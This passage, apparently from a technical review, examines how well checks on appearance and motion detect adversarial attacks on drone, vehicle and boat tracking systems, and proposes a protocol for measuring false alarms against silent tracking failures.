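VOGUES raised an alarm in 66.3 per cent of cases when the person opened an ordinary umbrella, which is more often than it did under the defence-aware attack. Xie and colleagues had to retrain part of VOGUES, so the original might do somewhat better. A third check, VisionGuard, monitors the drone's own movement for abrupt changes. In a simulator, it missed the attack at every setting tested, including those that produced false alarms on normal flight.

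Wide-area imagery provides little information for these checks. The WAMI detector only classifies objects as moving vehicles or not, so there is no finer class to compare with an object's motion. A track that switches to a car in the next lane still follows a real car before and after the switch, and the sideways step is too small to stand out.

The boat study is more useful as a model because its motion measurement does not come from the camera. *When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) considers uncrewed attack boats disguised as ordinary vessels. A shore camera assigns each vessel a class, and radar measures its motion. For each class, the check sets a limit on how fast a vessel may approach the protected site. The test used ships' own broadcast positions instead of radar, and added simulated attacks to the recorded approaches.

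The check flagged 94 to 95 per cent of disguised speedboats that came straight in at 15 to 20 knots. Boats travelling at 20 knots but 60 degrees off the direct line closed in more slowly, and the check flagged only 28 of 103. A boat that starts six nautical miles out and stays below the check's limit on closing speed needs at least 31 minutes to arrive. A pattern on the hull cannot change how the boat moves, so the attacker has to change its course or speed to evade the check.

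### Successive frames, road maps, appearance and a second sensor

**Successive frames.** The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes a monitor for ordinary video that flags objects which keep appearing and disappearing. In WAMI, such flicker is normal even without an attack. The lidar check in the table, from *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021), predicts where objects should be and compares this with the detector's output. Its developers left to future work attackers who insert a false car in several consecutive frames, which is the kind of attack that matters most to a tracker.

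**Road maps.** Huang and colleagues suggest using the road network to help a tracker return to the right car, and Man and colleagues suggest using road layouts and speed limits as extra evidence. Neither group tested a map against any attacker. A map could bend the predicted path along the road, which would address the joint filters' weakness in corners. It could also rule out a jump to the opposite carriageway. It would help much less with two cars travelling the same way in neighbouring lanes, because an alignment error of a few pixels can put a car in the wrong lane.

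**Appearance.** Wang and colleagues had pairs of people imitate adversarial trajectories on foot, in similar clothes and in different clothes. In a scenario where two people crossed in front of a camera on a car, the success rate against BoT-SORT, which compares appearance, was 37.5 per cent with similar clothes and 17.5 per cent with different clothes. Against SORT, which uses only motion, it was 37.5 per cent in both cases. The attackers did not know which tracker they faced, but wearing similar clothes is in effect a simple way to defeat appearance matching.

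Relying on appearance can also make tracking worse. Deep SORT, which uses appearance as its main criterion, swapped the identities of people wearing different clothes in 22.5 to 30 per cent of cases, even without an attack. Grey cars less than ten pixels long look far more alike than these people did.

Man and colleagues gave PercepGuard two extra inputs from a driving simulator, the speed of the camera car and the relative speed of the object. With these, it detected 99 per cent of defence-aware attacks on the camera alone. When the attacker also controlled the speed sensor and the lidar, it detected 73 per cent, less than the 86 per cent it had reached on real dashcam video without the extra inputs.

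Reifschneider's system is also assumed to raise an alarm when a radar track has no matching camera detection. In digital tests, hull patches hid up to 29 per cent of the boats from the camera, but the radar would still have shown them. The study did not test the matching. Matching fast cars would need accurate timing, because a car at 50 kilometres an hour moves 1.4 metres, or nearly three pixels, in a tenth of a second.

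### Measuring false alarms against lost tracks

An operator can measure the false-alarm rate on existing recordings. The moving vehicles in the WPAFB test video add up to roughly 100 hours of single-vehicle tracking. The operator would run the tracker on each vehicle and count the alarms per hour separately for open road, bends, junctions and places where bridges or trees block the view. The count has to include stopped vehicles.

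The next step is to add attacks to the same recordings. Deleting detections from the tracker's input is enough for a first test and requires no altered images. The operator would remove the target for one to four frames, with and without its neighbours, and then repeat the test with false detections added. Each run has one of four outcomes:

| | Car kept | Car lost |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | Unnecessary search for the car | Operator can look for the car |
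| **No alarm** | Tracker coped by itself | Silent failure |

Plotting silent failures against false alarms per hour at several alarm settings, with and without the joint filters, would show the trade-off at each setting and how much the filters help. Deleting detections shows only what happens if an attack succeeds, so a final test needs images altered by an attacker who knows the alarm rule and tries not to trigger it.

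Reifschneider's protocol has several rules worth copying. It sets the alarm limits using only normal traffic and measures the results on other recordings. An alarm before the simulated attack begins counts as a false alarm, even if the attack later succeeds. Missed attacks are included in the average warning time as zeros. Simulated attacks built on the same recorded trip count as a single trip in the error margins, because they share the same history.

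The last rule matters for the WAMI result, where all 16 attacked tracks come from one car in one scene. Even if they were 16 independent trials without a silent failure, the true rate of silent failure could be as high as 17 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that it is below 1 per cent would take about 300 independent trials with no silent failure.
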